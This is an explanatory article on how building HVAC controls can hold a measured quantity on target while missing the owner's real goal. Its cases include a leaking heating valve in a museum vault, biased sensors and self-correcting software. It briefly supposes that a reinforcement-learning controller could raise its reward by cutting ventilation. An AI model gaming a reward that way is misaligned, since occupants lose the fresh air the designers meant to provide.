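# Building control failures as field evidence on proxy optimisation

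## How building controls work and where a reading can part from the goal

Building controls are the sensors, computers and motors that run a building's heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC). A small shop may have one thermostat that turns a single rooftop machine on and off. A large office, hospital or museum usually has a building automation system (BAS), a network of computers that reads the building's sensors and controls its equipment. Owners want comfortable occupants, clean air, low energy bills and machinery that lasts. Instruments can measure these goals only partly, so the controls rely on quantities that are easy to measure, such as the temperature of the air in a duct.

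Keeping a measured quantity at its target usually gives a building's owners what they want. But engineers have documented a number of buildings where the quantity stayed on target and the owners still did not get what they wanted. These cases matter outside engineering because many other systems, including AI systems, also act on a measurable stand-in for what people want.

### The path of the air

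Many large buildings use central air handling units (AHUs), which mix, heat and cool air and blow it to many rooms. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the ten AHUs in a four-storey teaching building in Burnaby, Canada. This unit supplies six classrooms and an office area on the fourth floor.

The air travels in a circuit. It returns from the rooms, some of it leaves the building as exhaust, and the rest mixes with fresh air from outdoors. Three dampers, which are sets of pivoting blades that widen or narrow an air passage, determine how much air leaves, enters and recirculates. If x is the outdoor share of the mixture, the temperature of the mixed air is a weighted average:

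T_mixed = x · T_outdoor + (1 − x) · T_return

With outdoor air at 40°F, return air at 72°F and an outdoor share of 20%, the mixture comes to 65.6°F (about 19°C).

The mixed air then passes through a filter and over two banks of tubes, called coils. One carries hot water from a boiler and the other chilled water from a chiller. A motorised valve on each coil controls the flow of water, and so how much heat the air gains or loses. The air commonly meets the heating coil first, then the cooling coil, then the supply fan. One installation in the same review keeps the supply air, which is the air leaving the unit, at 55°F (13°C) all year.

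The correct valve and damper positions depend on the weather. In *Results from Field Testing of Embedded Air Handling Unit*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Schein (2006) divides occupied hours into four normal modes: heating, cooling with outdoor air alone, chilled-water cooling with the outdoor dampers fully open, and chilled-water cooling with outdoor air at its minimum. The heating and cooling valves should not both be open in any of these modes, and Schein treats it as a sign of a fault when they are.

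Ducts carry the supply air to terminal units, which are boxes near the rooms that control how much air enters and may reheat it. Each box serves a zone, meaning a room or group of rooms with one thermostat. The University of Michigan's *Typical Pneumatic VAV Unit w/ Reheat Coil Control Diagram* describes how one such box works. When the room is too warm, the thermostat first closes the valve on the box's small heating coil, then opens the air damper from its minimum towards its maximum if the room needs more cooling. When the room is too cold, the damper closes to its minimum before the heating valve opens.

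Warming centrally cooled air a second time is called reheat. It is an ordinary part of the design, because one central machine sends air at one temperature to rooms with different needs, but the building pays to cool the air and then pays again to warm it. Central supply also spreads trouble. A chapter of the engineers' handbook, ASHRAE's *Air Handling and Distribution*, points out that the failure of a fan or a cooling-coil valve affects every zone on the unit. (ASHRAE is the American Society of Heating, Refrigerating and Air-Conditioning Engineers, whose guidelines set much of the practice in the field.)

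### The feedback loop

A feedback loop connects a sensor to a valve, damper or fan. The loop has a setpoint, which is the target value for the sensor's reading, such as a supply air temperature of 55°F. The controller subtracts the reading from the setpoint to get an error, uses the error to adjust the valve, damper or fan, and repeats the calculation every few seconds or minutes.

The crudest version only switches equipment on and off, which usually makes a room swing by at least 2°F. Most HVAC loops, according to Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues, use at least the proportional-integral (PI) rule:

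u(t) = K_p · e(t) + K_i · ∫₀ᵗ e(τ) dτ

Here u is the command to the valve, e is the error, and K_p and K_i are constants that a technician tunes. The proportional term responds to the error at this moment: a bigger error moves the valve further. The integral term adds up all the error so far, so it keeps pushing for as long as any error remains. (For a cooling valve the sign is reversed, so that air above the setpoint opens the valve.)

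With the proportional term alone, the valve stays open only while some error remains, so controllers add an integral term. In an example from *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020), proportional gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave 50%, 33% and 17% of the requested change unmet, and at a gain of 8 the system becomes unstable. Adding the integral term removes the leftover error completely. To see why, suppose the loop has settled, so that the control signal u and the error e are constant. If e were not zero, the integral would keep changing and u could not be constant, so e must be zero.

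Åström and Murray note that this argument requires only that the loop reaches an equilibrium, not that the equipment is linear or unchanging. The guarantee is therefore very strong, but it covers only the reading, not the accuracy of the sensor or the amount of heating and cooling used to reach that reading.

### Goals and proxies

A proxy is a measurable quantity that a controller steers by in place of what its owners want. The usual proxies in a building look roughly like this:

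| What owners want | What the controller reads | What the reading can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort | Air temperature at one thermostat per zone | Draughts, humidity, sun on a desk, the far end of the zone |
| Clean air | Position of the outdoor air damper, or carbon dioxide in the room | The actual airflow, and pollutants that people do not exhale |
| Low energy use | Supply air temperature, duct pressure | Heating and cooling that cancel each other |
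| Long equipment life | On/off status, alarms | Wear from constant opening and closing |

Each of these proxies is reasonable but imperfect. Temperature is a large part of comfort, but in a survey of two Norwegian buildings cited by Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues, poor air quality and lack of natural light each rated 9 out of 10 as influences on comfort, and uncomfortable temperature rated 8. Engineers have often taken 1,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide as a sign of adequate ventilation, but the meaning of that number depends on how many people are in the room and how the air is supplied. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin* (Saad Saoud, 2026) repeats this caution from US government guidance. The goals also conflict with each other. For example, more outdoor air is good for the occupants but raises the energy bill on a very hot or cold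 day.

The proxy gap is the difference between how well a system meets the proxy and how well it meets the real goal. Suppose a thermostat hangs above a photocopier and reads 72°F, its setpoint, while the people across the room sit at 68°F. The system meets its proxy perfectly but leaves those people uncomfortable. Proxy optimisation means choosing actions because they improve the proxy, whether or not they serve the goal. A familiar worry about this is Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

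Drift is a proxy gap that widens over time because equipment, sensors, settings or the use of the building change while the control rule stays the same. Engineers also use the word for a sensor's error growing with age, which is one cause of a widening gap. Other causes include a valve wearing out or a storeroom becoming an office.

### Three kinds of controller

The PI loop described above holds a fixed setpoint of 55°F, which someone chose for it. The loop moves a valve until the error disappears. It optimises its proxy only in this limited sense, because it does not compare alternatives or search for a cheaper way to hold that temperature.

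A reset raises or lowers the setpoint according to demand. In an update to its guideline on control sequences, ASHRAE (2024) describes a widely used form called trim and respond. A zone or other piece of equipment that is not getting enough air, cooling or heat sends a "request" upstream. The rule trims the setpoint step by step to save energy, and raises it again when the number of requests exceeds a threshold.

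ASHRAE's example rule sets the air pressure that a supply fan maintains in the duct. A terminal unit counts as unsatisfied, and sends a request, when its damper is more than 95% open. Every two minutes the rule compares the number of requests, R, with the number it ignores, here 2. If R is 2 or less, the pressure setpoint falls by 10 pascals. If R is greater, the setpoint rises by 15 × (R − 2) pascals, up to a limit of 37 per step. Starting from 120 pascals, the setpoint falls to 110 after one request and to 100 after two requests at the next step. It then rises to 115 after three requests, to 145 after four, and to 182 after six, where the limit applies.

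The proxy here is the number of requests, which stands in for whether the rooms have enough air. The rule works well if the requests reflect real need. If three terminal units each sent one request continuously, the setpoint in ASHRAE's example would climb from 120 pascals to its ceiling of 370 in about 34 minutes and stay there.

Other controllers search for actions that score well on an objective. Some use a mathematical model of the building to plan ahead. Others use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues give a typical reward for a building:

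reward = −(w_E × energy cost + w_C × degrees outside the comfort band, summed over zones)

The weights w_E and w_C set how much discomfort the owner will accept for a given saving. According to the review, the learning program maximises the reward "exactly as written", so omissions from the formula matter. The formula's energy cost covers only the system's electricity, so in a building with a gas boiler it would leave out the cost of heat from the boiler. The formula also has no term for fresh air, so a program could improve its score by cutting ventilation. One design in the review handles ventilation outside the reward, with a separate rule that overrides any action that would push carbon dioxide above 1,000 parts per million.

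Buildings often stack these controllers. Åström and Murray describe advanced control systems as hierarchies in which the upper layers send setpoints to simple loops that connect to the sensors and valves. A learning program at the top is therefore exposed to every bad sensor and leaking valve below it.

### Why feedback hides faults

Feedback is meant to cancel disturbances. When students fill a lecture room, their body heat warms the air, the reading rises above the setpoint, and the loop adds cooling until the reading comes back. The loop does this without any information about the students. Åström and Murray describe the general result that, after a lasting disturbance, the measured quantity returns to its earlier value and the controller's output settles at a new value that compensates for the disturbance.

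A fault is also a disturbance. Suppose the heating valve in an air handling unit fails to close fully, and the leak warms the air by 3°F before it reaches the cooling coil. The supply air reading rises, the integral term grows, and the cooling valve opens until the coil removes the extra 3°F and the reading returns to 55°F. The boiler is now heating air that the chiller then has to cool, and the only sign of this in the loop is that the cooling valve is further open than it should be. Nothing in the error signal shows whether the extra heat comes from a leaking valve or a full room. In a masked fault like this one, another part of the system cancels the fault's effect on the controlled reading.

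If a sensor reads b degrees too high, the control loop still drives the reading to the setpoint, so the true temperature settles b degrees below the setpoint. Chahine and Noura (2026), in *BRICK-Automated Virtual Temperature Sensors for Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation, and Discrimination*, explain that an alarm on the sensor's own reading will therefore not detect the fault. The symptoms appear instead in valve positions and neighbouring sensors. They cite an earlier simulation in which other researchers added a 2°C bias to a room sensor, and the anomaly appeared in the position of the cooling valve.

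Salsbury and Diamond, in *Implemention and Testing of a Fault Detection Software Tool*, built a tool on this idea and tried it on a large air handling unit in a federal office building in San Francisco. It was an early form of fault detection and diagnostics (FDD), software that searches building data for signs of faults. The tool calculated the valve and damper commands expected in a healthy system and compared them with the actual commands, to flag a loop that needed larger commands than it should to hold its setpoint. It also raised an alarm when the reading stayed away from the setpoint, because a loop can mask a fault only up to a point. Once a valve is fully open, for example, the loop can no longer compensate and the error shows in the reading.

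The test revealed leaking return-air dampers and a cooling coil running on warmer water than the design assumed, because the chillers were off. Salsbury and Diamond also found that they could not use the system's normal operation as the baseline of correct operation their method needed, because the system already had faults.

### Four ways a reading can part from the goal

Most of the documented failures fit one of four descriptions.

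- The reading is wrong. A supply air sensor reads 4°F too high, and the loop delivers air 4°F too cold while the operator's screen shows the setpoint.
- The reading is right but its cost is unmeasured. A museum storage vault stays at the correct temperature while a cooling coil removes the heat from a leaking heating valve.
- A person has replaced the automatic command. A technician sets a damper fully open during a repair and leaves the manual override in place afterwards, so the damper stays open whatever the weather.
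- The demand signal comes from faulty equipment. A room with a broken damper keeps sending requests for more air, and the central fan raises the pressure for the whole building.

These faults are ordinary. BPA's *Self Correcting HVAC Controls* (2009), from a project for the Bonneville Power Administration, a US federal power agency, names both biased sensors and controllers left in manual override. Engineers use the term "rogue zone" for a zone that keeps sending requests for more air or cooling because of a fault or a setpoint it cannot reach. ASHRAE warns that a single rogue zone can hold a trim-and-respond setpoint at its maximum and prevent any saving. The demand signal can also be misleading when no equipment is broken. In another 2024 update to the same guideline, ASHRAE (2024) corrected logic that could generate requests even when the loop or valve behind them was not above 95%, the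 level that is supposed to indicate need.

However, a wrong reading does not always have much effect on the outcome. Saad Saoud simulated 20 zones over 30 days, comparing a controller that boosted ventilation whenever measured carbon dioxide reached 1,000 parts per million with an ideal controller that used the true values. Their decisions differed 2.59% of the time with ordinary sensor errors and 7.00% of the time with eight times the sensor drift. Yet energy use, comfort and the time spent above 1,000 parts per million hardly changed.

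Two features of the simulation probably explain much of this. The sensor errors varied at random, so with ordinary sensors the unnecessary boosts (1.31% of decisions) almost balanced the missed ones (1.29%). Errors that always went in the same direction would not balance out. The boost also had a limited effect on carbon dioxide. Levels exceeded the threshold 41% of the time under the ideal controller and 48% with no control at all, so bad decisions could do little to make things worse. The model does not represent any real building, but its results are still a reason not to count every sensor error as a missed goal.

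### Why buildings are offered as evidence

The EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, counted 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States in 2018, with 96.4 billion square feet of floor space. Central control systems are more common in larger buildings. Nadel (2025), in *Building Energy Management Control Systems for Small and Medium Commercial Buildings*, reports from the same survey that about 70% of buildings over 100,000 square feet have one, compared with 11% of those under 10,000.

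Building controls also run for years, which gives drift time to develop, and they produce records. *The Smart Buildings Control Suite* (2024) draws on data from 11 North American buildings over six years, though no single building covers the whole period. Chahine and Noura mention a shared collection with more than nine billion data points from 90 buildings. *A labeled dataset for building HVAC systems* provides data from systems with and without known faults.

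Perhaps most usefully, someone can often check the goal independently of the proxy. An engineer who doubts a temperature sensor can hold a second thermometer beside it, and one who suspects a leaking valve can close it and feel whether the pipe stays hot. But someone has to make these checks. Salsbury and Diamond found that operators and maintenance staff analysed little of the data their systems produced, and Schein writes that failures to perform as designed often go unnoticed for long periods. The published cases are therefore those that somebody eventually noticed, and they may not be typical of the rest.

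## A leaking heating valve in a museum storage vault

Somebody did eventually notice a fault in a museum's art storage vault. Rebecca Ellis, an engineer who tests and adjusts the systems of existing buildings, wrote it up as a puzzle for a trade magazine. One month's column showed a graph of the control system's records, and the next month's explained what was wrong.

*Art StorageVault AHU Trend Analysis* (Ellis, 2011) describes an underground vault in a northern climate that was usually dark and empty. The museum's conservators expected it to stay at 70°F and 40% to 50% relative humidity all year. The vault had its own air handling unit, with a chilled water coil, a hot water coil, a humidifier and a constant-volume fan. An outdoor air damper stayed at its minimum opening to keep the vault at slightly higher pressure than its surroundings.

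The building automation system recorded three temperatures, the two valve commands and the status of the heating pump every 15 minutes for about ten days in the fall of 2006. Nobody had complained about the vault. Ellis collected the records during a museum-wide retrocommissioning, a systematic check of whether an existing building's systems still do what the owner needs.

### How Ellis found the leak

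The vault stayed at a steady 70°F, so the system was working very well by the measure that mattered most to the conservators. The hot water valve opened a few times to rewarm air that the cooling coil had chilled to remove moisture. The rest of the time, the controller commanded it fully shut. The chilled water valve was 30% to 40% open, and its small movements matched those in the supply air temperature, which also averaged about 70°F.

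The mixed air entering the coils was consistently about 65°F, which was odd. It meant the air was gaining 5°F inside the machine even though the heating valve was shut and the cooling valve was partly open.

Ellis (2012) identifies the source of the heat by elimination in *Public Art Gallery AHU Trend Analysis*. A fan always warms the air somewhat, but this fan and motor were too small to account for the whole rise. The steam humidifier was inactive and could have added only a little heat. The only other source between the two temperature sensors was the hot water coil, so Ellis concluded that hot water was leaking past the closed valve. The chilled water valve had opened to remove the surplus heat. Repairing the hot water valve saved over $4,000 a year in heating and cooling.

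Nobody at the museum knew about the leak because the vault never got too warm. The operator's screen showed the valve as "closed", but this was the controller's command, not a measurement of the valve's position or the flow of water. BetterBricks' *AHU preheat/heating coil and cooling coil* (2017), a troubleshooting guide for building operators, lists several reasons a valve can leak despite a correct command, including damaged sealing surfaces and a motor too weak to close the valve against the pump's pressure.

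The time of year probably helped Ellis. In the fall, cool outdoor air brought the mixture down to 65°F, below the temperature of the supply air, and a cooling coil cannot warm air. On a hot day, the mixed air would have entered above 70°F and left at 70°F, just as it would in a working unit that was cooling. Ellis could not have detected the leak from those two temperatures.

The case rests on one engineer's account, written to teach readers how to interpret graphs. Ellis does not name the museum or say whether the saving was metered or calculated. A mixed air sensor that read several degrees too low could also have produced part of the pattern. Ellis's report that the repair ended the wasteful heating and cooling makes a leak the better explanation, but the dollar figure is less certain than the diagnosis.

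### The heat balance

Ellis gives no airflow, so working out the size of the waste requires some assumptions. Suppose that the fan moves 2,000 cubic feet of air a minute and warms it by 1°F, that the leak adds 10°F, and that the cooling coil removes 6°F. The supply air temperature is then:

T_supply = 65 + 1 + 10 − 6 = 70°F

The usual formula for the heat that an airstream gains or loses is:

heat flow (Btu per hour) = 1.08 × airflow (cubic feet per minute) × temperature change (°F)

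A Btu, or British thermal unit, is roughly the heat that warms a pound of water by 1°F. The constant 1.08 is the density of air (0.075 pounds per cubic foot) times its heat capacity (0.24 Btu per pound per °F) times 60 minutes. With the assumed figures:

- The leak adds 1.08 × 2,000 × 10 = 21,600 Btu an hour.
- The cooling coil removes 1.08 × 2,000 × 6 = 12,960 Btu an hour.
- The fan adds 1.08 × 2,000 × 1 = 2,160 Btu an hour.

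The net gain is 10,800 Btu an hour, which matches the 5°F rise from 65°F to 70°F.

Some of the leaked heat was useful. If the air had to leave at 70°F, a unit with a working valve would also have needed to warm it by 4°F beyond the fan's contribution, which takes 8,640 Btu an hour. The other 12,960 Btu an hour was wasted. The museum paid to produce that heat in the boiler and then to remove it with the chiller.

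Over a full year, the leak wastes about 114 million Btu of heat. Suppose gas costs $10 per million Btu, the boiler is 80% efficient, electricity costs 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, and the chiller plant removes 3.5 units of heat for each unit of electricity. The waste then costs about $2,400 a year, roughly $1,400 for gas and $950 for electricity. Ellis's figure of over $4,000 is therefore plausible for a somewhat larger unit, a worse leak or higher prices.

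The recorded temperatures show that there was a leak, but they do not show how big it was. They determine only the difference between the heat that the leak added and the heat that the coil removed. With the same assumed fan and airflow, all of these combinations give the same supply air temperature:

| Leak adds | Cooling removes | Supply air | Heat cancelled by cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4°F | 0°F | 70°F | 0 Btu an hour |
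| 10°F | 6°F | 70°F | 12,960 Btu an hour |
| 20°F | 16°F | 70°F | 34,560 Btu an hour |

The open chilled water valve rules out the first row. Choosing between the other rows would require measuring the cooling itself, because the heat removed at a given valve opening depends on the water's temperature and pressure.

For the vault's owners, temperature was a good but incomplete proxy. Conservators care about a storage room's temperature almost for its own sake, and they got the temperature they wanted. The proxy missed only energy use, which the control loop did not measure.

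### Valves that took turns in the galleries

Ellis states that the next air handling unit in the series was in the same museum. It was larger and served the public galleries, supplying air to several zones, each with its own reheat coil. This time Ellis recorded the readings every minute for one day in the fall of 2006.

*Single-Zone AHU Trend Analysis* (Ellis, 2012) reports that the heating and cooling valves opened alternately. The hot water valve opened fully, and the supply air rose to between 75°F and 80°F before the valve received a signal to close. The chilled water valve then opened fully and too quickly, and the air fell below 55°F. The hot water valve opened again, and the cycle repeated for as long as the unit ran. The analysis gives the setpoint as 65°F, but the description of the unit gives the supply air temperature as 55°F.

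The fault was in the tuning of the control loop, not in the valves. Outdoor air was between 50°F and 60°F during the hours in question, so the unit should have been able to supply air at 65°F by mixing outdoor and return air, without the boiler or chiller. A technician retuned the loop in software, and Ellis estimated the saving at $12,500 a year, about three times the figure for the vault.

The supply air in the galleries was plainly off target, whereas the vault's leak had left every controlled reading on target. But the museum judged the system by the rooms, which stayed fairly steady because the reheat coils evened out some of the temperature swings and the large volume of air in the galleries absorbed much of the rest. Staff therefore assumed the system was working well. Ellis remarks that such cycling is very easy to see on a graph but very hard to notice when standing next to the machine.

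Ellis seems to have kept using the same example for years. *Making the Most of Existing Healthcare Facility HVAC Systems* (Ellis, 2023) shows a graph from 27 and 28 September 2006 with an overheating hot water valve, an overcooling chilled water valve and the same figure of $12,500 a year. The talk lists leaking valves and badly tuned loops among the common causes of simultaneous heating and cooling.

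In a third example from the series, Ellis describes a unit whose return air stayed within 1°F of 71°F and within 2 percentage points of 50% relative humidity. To hold these conditions in August, the unit kept opening its humidifier to as much as 30%, while its chilled water valve swung between about 20% and nearly fully open to dry the air. Its hot water valve moved between 20% and 60% open to offset the overcooling.

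Ellis believed that the humidifying and drying loops both had a setpoint of 50%, so that each reacted to the other's overshoot several times an hour. The proposed remedy was to humidify below 49%, dry above 51%, and retune the loops. The very tight control was partly a symptom of the problem, since a small gap between the setpoints would have let the humidity vary slightly more and saved steam.

### Leaks in the laboratory and in simulation

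Ellis's columns describe faults found in working buildings, where nobody could compare the faulty machine with an identical one that worked properly. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Iowa Energy Center could make that comparison in *Results from Simulation and Laboratory Testing* (Castro, Schein and colleagues, 2003), because they used two identical air handling units at a test building in Iowa. They partly opened a bypass around one unit's heating valve, so that a little hot water flowed through the coil even when the valve was shut.

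The leak was only about 2% to 3% of the coil's full water flow. With 0.044 litres of water a second leaking through the coil, the air warmed by 4.6°C (about 8°F) at an airflow of 0.80 cubic metres a second (roughly 1,700 cubic feet a minute). At twice the airflow, it warmed by 2.8°C (5°F). The 10°F of warming assumed for the vault is therefore reasonable, even for a valve that is almost closed.

On two summer days the researchers' diagnostic tool, which checked the unit's temperatures and commands against rules for healthy operation, found nothing wrong. The chilled water valve had opened further, which kept the supply air at its setpoint. In winter the same kind of leak was much easier to detect. The unit was cooling with outdoor air and both water valves should have been shut, but on one January day the air warmed by about 7°C between the mixing box and the supply duct, compared with 2.5°C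 in the healthy twin. This is consistent with the role cool weather appears to have played in the vault.

In summer simulations by Castro and colleagues, a 25% leak pushed the cooling valve fully open and the supply air still became too warm, while a 10% leak stayed hidden. Leaks that last for years are therefore likely to be small enough for the cooling coil to cancel. But the simulated leaks were probably too severe for their nominal size. In winter, the 10% leak implied mixed air below freezing, which would cause a real unit's frost protection to shut it down. The researchers concluded that the model should use smaller leaks.

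An earlier NIST report, *Using the Virtual Cybernetic Building Testbed and FDD Test Shell for FDD Tool Development* (Bushby, Castro and colleagues, 2001), explains how the simulated faults worked. The team modelled leaks of 10%, 25% and 40% of full flow in the heating valve, the cooling valve and the air dampers. To measure a leak's effect on temperature, they fixed the fan speeds, damper positions and entering conditions and turned off the feedback, because the controls would otherwise have compensated for part of that effect.

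The report predicted that a leaking heating valve would waste energy in every mode except heating. A leaking cooling valve instead chills air that the unit then has to heat, and it can force the unit into heating mode when outdoor air alone would have been enough.

Some faults made almost no difference. An outdoor air damper stuck open had no observable symptoms while the unit ran. In this design the damper was never less than 40% open during occupied hours, and the recirculation damper still moved as it should, so the share of outdoor air in the mixture was nearly the same as in normal operation. A leak through the outdoor damper had no effect because it matters only when the damper is meant to be shut, as during a morning warm-up, which the simulation did not include.

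These results are a check on the vault case because they show that a hidden fault need not create a proxy gap. The leaking heating valve and the stuck damper both left the supply air temperature where it should be, but only the leaking valve wasted energy. The stuck damper was harmless only under some conditions. Bushby and colleagues warn that in cold weather an open damper could freeze the coils in a unit with no return fan, or in any unit that is switched off.

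Stuck valves produce a wider range of outcomes. Rosato, El Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Assessment of Valves' Fault Severities in an Air-Handling Unit*, fixed the cooling and heating valves of a real unit in southern Italy at openings from 0% to 100%, in both winter and summer. Daily electricity use, emissions and operating costs rose by 0.6% to 96.1%, depending on the case. In the worst cases the unit also lost most of its ability to keep the room's temperature and humidity within the desired range, so the occupants would have had a good chance of noticing.

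### Measurements that would have exposed the faults

The most direct check for a leaking heating valve is to measure the air temperature immediately before and after the heating coil. Ellis lists the vault's cooling coil ahead of its heating coil. With the assumed figures, the air would enter at 65°F, leave the cooling coil at 59°F, leave the heating coil at 69°F and reach 70°F after the fan. Whatever the weather, a 10°F rise across a coil whose valve is supposedly shut is hard to explain except by a leak. Castro and colleagues also note that a sensor between the two coils would reveal a leak that the cooling otherwise masks.

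A heat meter, which calculates the heat delivered from the water's flow and drop in temperature, would reveal the leak. In the worked example, it would read 21,600 Btu an hour when it should read zero. This reading would also measure the size of the leak, which the vault's air temperatures could not do.

An operator can check for the leak without new sensors by briefly shutting both valves. According to BetterBricks, the supply air should then be warmer than the mixed air only because of heat from the fan, usually by about 2°F and by at most about 4°F in high-pressure systems. In the worked example, a unit without a leak would deliver air at 66°F, but the leaking one would deliver it at 76°F because the cooling coil would no longer be removing the extra heat. The operator can also compare the temperatures of the pipes entering and leaving the coil, with a thermometer or carefully by touch.

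The other faults call for different checks:

| Fault | What stayed steady | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking heating valve in the vault | Vault temperature | Air temperature on both sides of the heating coil, a heat meter, or a test with both valves shut |
| Badly tuned valves in the gallery unit | Gallery temperature and humidity | A graph of the supply air and valve commands, or heat meters showing both coils in use on a mild day |
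| Humidifier and cooling coil working against each other | Return air temperature and humidity | Steam use in August, or a graph of the humidifier and valve commands |
| Outdoor damper stuck open in the NIST simulation | Share of outdoor air | A look at the damper after a command to close |

An operator has to know what a unit is for to tell whether simultaneous heating and cooling is a fault. BetterBricks points out that a unit controlling humidity may properly cool air to dry it and then reheat it, as the vault's unit did a few times during the ten days.

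Ellis recommends an alarm for heating and cooling valves that are open at the same time. If it relied on the valve commands, this alarm would also have missed the leak in the vault, because the controller had commanded the hot water valve shut. She also suggests an alarm on a temperature rise across the heating coil, which would have caught the leak but needs a temperature reading on each side of the coil.

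Many buildings lack the necessary instruments. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Fault detection and diagnosis for heat recovery ventilation using 4S3F method*, examined the design diagrams of 18 air handling units in 18 Dutch public buildings. Supply air temperature and most commands to valves, fans and dampers were available in at least 16 units, but at most five had a sensor for water flow through a coil. Wang and colleagues attribute this pattern partly to cost, and observe that owners install sensors mostly to run the equipment and seldom to diagnose it or save energy.

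## Sensors that read wrong and setpoints moved to compensate

Most air handling units have a supply air temperature sensor, and the control loop depends on it completely. If the sensor reads 2°F too high, the controller opens the chilled water valve until the reading reaches the 55°F setpoint. The operator's screen then shows 55°F, but the air is at 53°F.

If the unit moves 10,000 cubic feet of air a minute, the extra cooling is:

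1.08 × 10,000 × 2 = 21,600 Btu an hour

The true figure is higher on a humid day because the colder coil also removes more moisture. With the chiller plant and electricity price assumed for the museum vault, 21,600 Btu an hour costs about 18 cents an hour, which is too little to notice on a large building's bill.

Reheating in the rooms may waste more energy. A room that needs cooling can take slightly less of the colder air, which wastes little. But a room whose terminal unit is already at its minimum airflow has to warm the air by the same 2°F that the central coil removed. If every room is at minimum airflow, reheat adds up to another 21,600 Btu an hour.

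### Why the alarm stays silent

The usual alarm does not catch a sensor error, though many operators would expect it to. It compares the sensor's reading with the setpoint, and the control loop has already removed that difference. As long as the coil can keep up, the alarm does not go off, whether the sensor is wrong by 2°F or 10°F.

Castro and colleagues tested this on their pair of identical units in Iowa. They made one unit's supply air sensor read 1.7°C (3°F) too high on one summer day and 2.8°C (5°F) too high on the next. Their diagnostic tool had an alarm for readings more than 1.7°C from the setpoint, but it did not go off on either day. The tool's only warning was for an hour of apparently insufficient outdoor air, which the researchers judged a false alarm.

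In winter the tool found the fault by comparing the supply air and mixed air temperatures, as it had with the leaking heating valve. In the unit with the larger sensor error, the supply air appeared to be about 5.0°C warmer than the mixed air, twice the difference in the twin unit without the fault. The tool flagged the mismatch for 6 to 11 hours on each of three days.

The setpoint alarm did go off for two hours on one of those winter days, but for another reason. An outdoor air damper had stuck and then opened abruptly, and the rush of cold air tripped the frost protection and shut the unit down.

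Even comparing two sensors would often miss an error of 2°F. The tool allowed 2°F for heat from the fan and 3°F for uncertainty, so it gave a warning only when the supply air read more than 5°F above the mixed air. If the fan did add 2°F, a supply air sensor reading 2°F too high would bring the difference to only 4°F.

A working sensor can also give a wrong reading because of its location. *Virtual calibration of a supply air temperature sensor in rooftop air conditioning* (2013) reports experiments on rooftop units with gas heating. Hot air leaves the burner at uneven temperatures, so the manufacturer's single sensor could not measure the true supply temperature in heating mode. Recalibrating the sensor would not help much, because its errors were erratic.

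### Software that tries to correct its own sensors

*Self-Correcting HVAC Controls Project Final Report* (Fernandez, Brambley and colleagues, 2009) describes how the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) tried to make a control system find and correct sensor errors without human help. The Bonneville Power Administration and the US Department of Energy funded the work. The software looked for constant errors, or biases, in the temperature and humidity sensors for outdoor, return and mixed air. It did not cover the supply air sensor, which the team left for later.

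The researchers used a real air handling unit in a laboratory in Richland, Washington, and created the faults in software. One calculation added a chosen error to a correct reading before the controller received it, and another subtracted whatever correction the software had worked out:

corrected reading = true reading + added error − correction

A perfect correction would equal the added error. This arrangement let the team create faults of known size without damaging any equipment.

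Every five minutes the software made two passive checks, which use only the readings from normal operation. The first was whether the mixed air temperature lay between the outdoor and return temperatures, as it physically must. The other calculated the outdoor share of the mixture and compared it with the share expected at that damper position, usually 30%:

outdoor share = (T_mixed − T_return) / (T_outdoor − T_return)

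Both checks allowed for some uncertainty in each sensor, normally 2°F. This was realistic, since the laboratory's own outdoor and return air probes were accurate only to within 2°F.

The calculated share of outdoor air is much more sensitive to errors in some sensors than in others. If the outdoor air is at 50°F, the return air at 70°F and the mixture at 64°F, the share is 30%. If the mixed air sensor reads 8°F too low, the calculated share rises to 70%. If the return air sensor reads 8°F too low, the calculated share is negative, which is impossible. But if the outdoor sensor reads 8°F too low, the calculated share falls only to 21%, because the outdoor temperature appears only in the denominator.

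The tests showed the same weakness. The software raised no false alarms in 16 hours of fault-free operation. It detected the fault in seven of 13 runs with a biased temperature sensor, missing three return air errors of 3°F or 5°F and all three outdoor air errors of 8°F. Fernandez and colleagues estimated the smallest detectable errors as roughly 3°F to 5°F for mixed air, 4°F to 6°F for return air and 8°F to 15°F for outdoor air. The 2°F error in the opening example is smaller than any of these.

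The weather also affected which sensor errors the software could detect. When the outdoor and return temperatures are close together, an error of a few degrees can push the mixed air reading outside the range between them, but when they are far apart, the reading stays inside it. The researchers argued that this need not matter much, because the software can wait for better conditions and a fault may do little harm until then, though they said this required further analysis.

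### How leaking dampers led to the wrong sensor

Once a passive check had found a problem, the software took control of the dampers to identify the faulty part. It shut the outdoor air damper, so that the mixed air should match the return air. It then opened that damper fully and shut the return air damper, so that the mixed air should match the outdoor air. The results led to one of four conclusions:

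| Mixed air matches return air | Mixed air matches outdoor air | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Outdoor air sensor is wrong |
| No | Yes | Return air sensor is wrong |
| No | No | Mixed air sensor is wrong |
| Yes | Yes | Damper setting is wrong |

This reasoning assumes that a shut damper stops the air, but in the laboratory unit about 10% still leaked through. With the outdoor and return air 20°F apart, a 10% leak changes the mixed air temperature by 2°F, which was the whole allowance for sensor error. Two correct sensors could therefore give readings that seemed inconsistent, and the software would conclude that the mixed air sensor was faulty.

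In two of the seven runs where the software detected a biased sensor, it identified the wrong one. In one of these runs, the return air sensor read 3°F too low. The researchers had reduced the allowance to 1°F to make the fault detectable, and the leak left the mixed air 2.2°F warmer than the outdoor air. The software lowered the readings of the healthy mixed air sensor by 2.3°F to match the faulty sensor, so both gave roughly the same reading, which was too low. When the team repeated the run in slightly different conditions, the software correctly identified the faulty sensor.

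The software made a similar mistake when every sensor was correct. The researchers had set the outdoor damper's minimum position too low, and the software "corrected" the mixed air sensor by 5.2°F. Widening the allowance to 3°F produced the right diagnosis, but the software could then detect only larger faults. Fernandez and colleagues recommended measuring each unit's leakage and including it in the calculations. They warned that software that corrects the wrong fault could do more harm than good.

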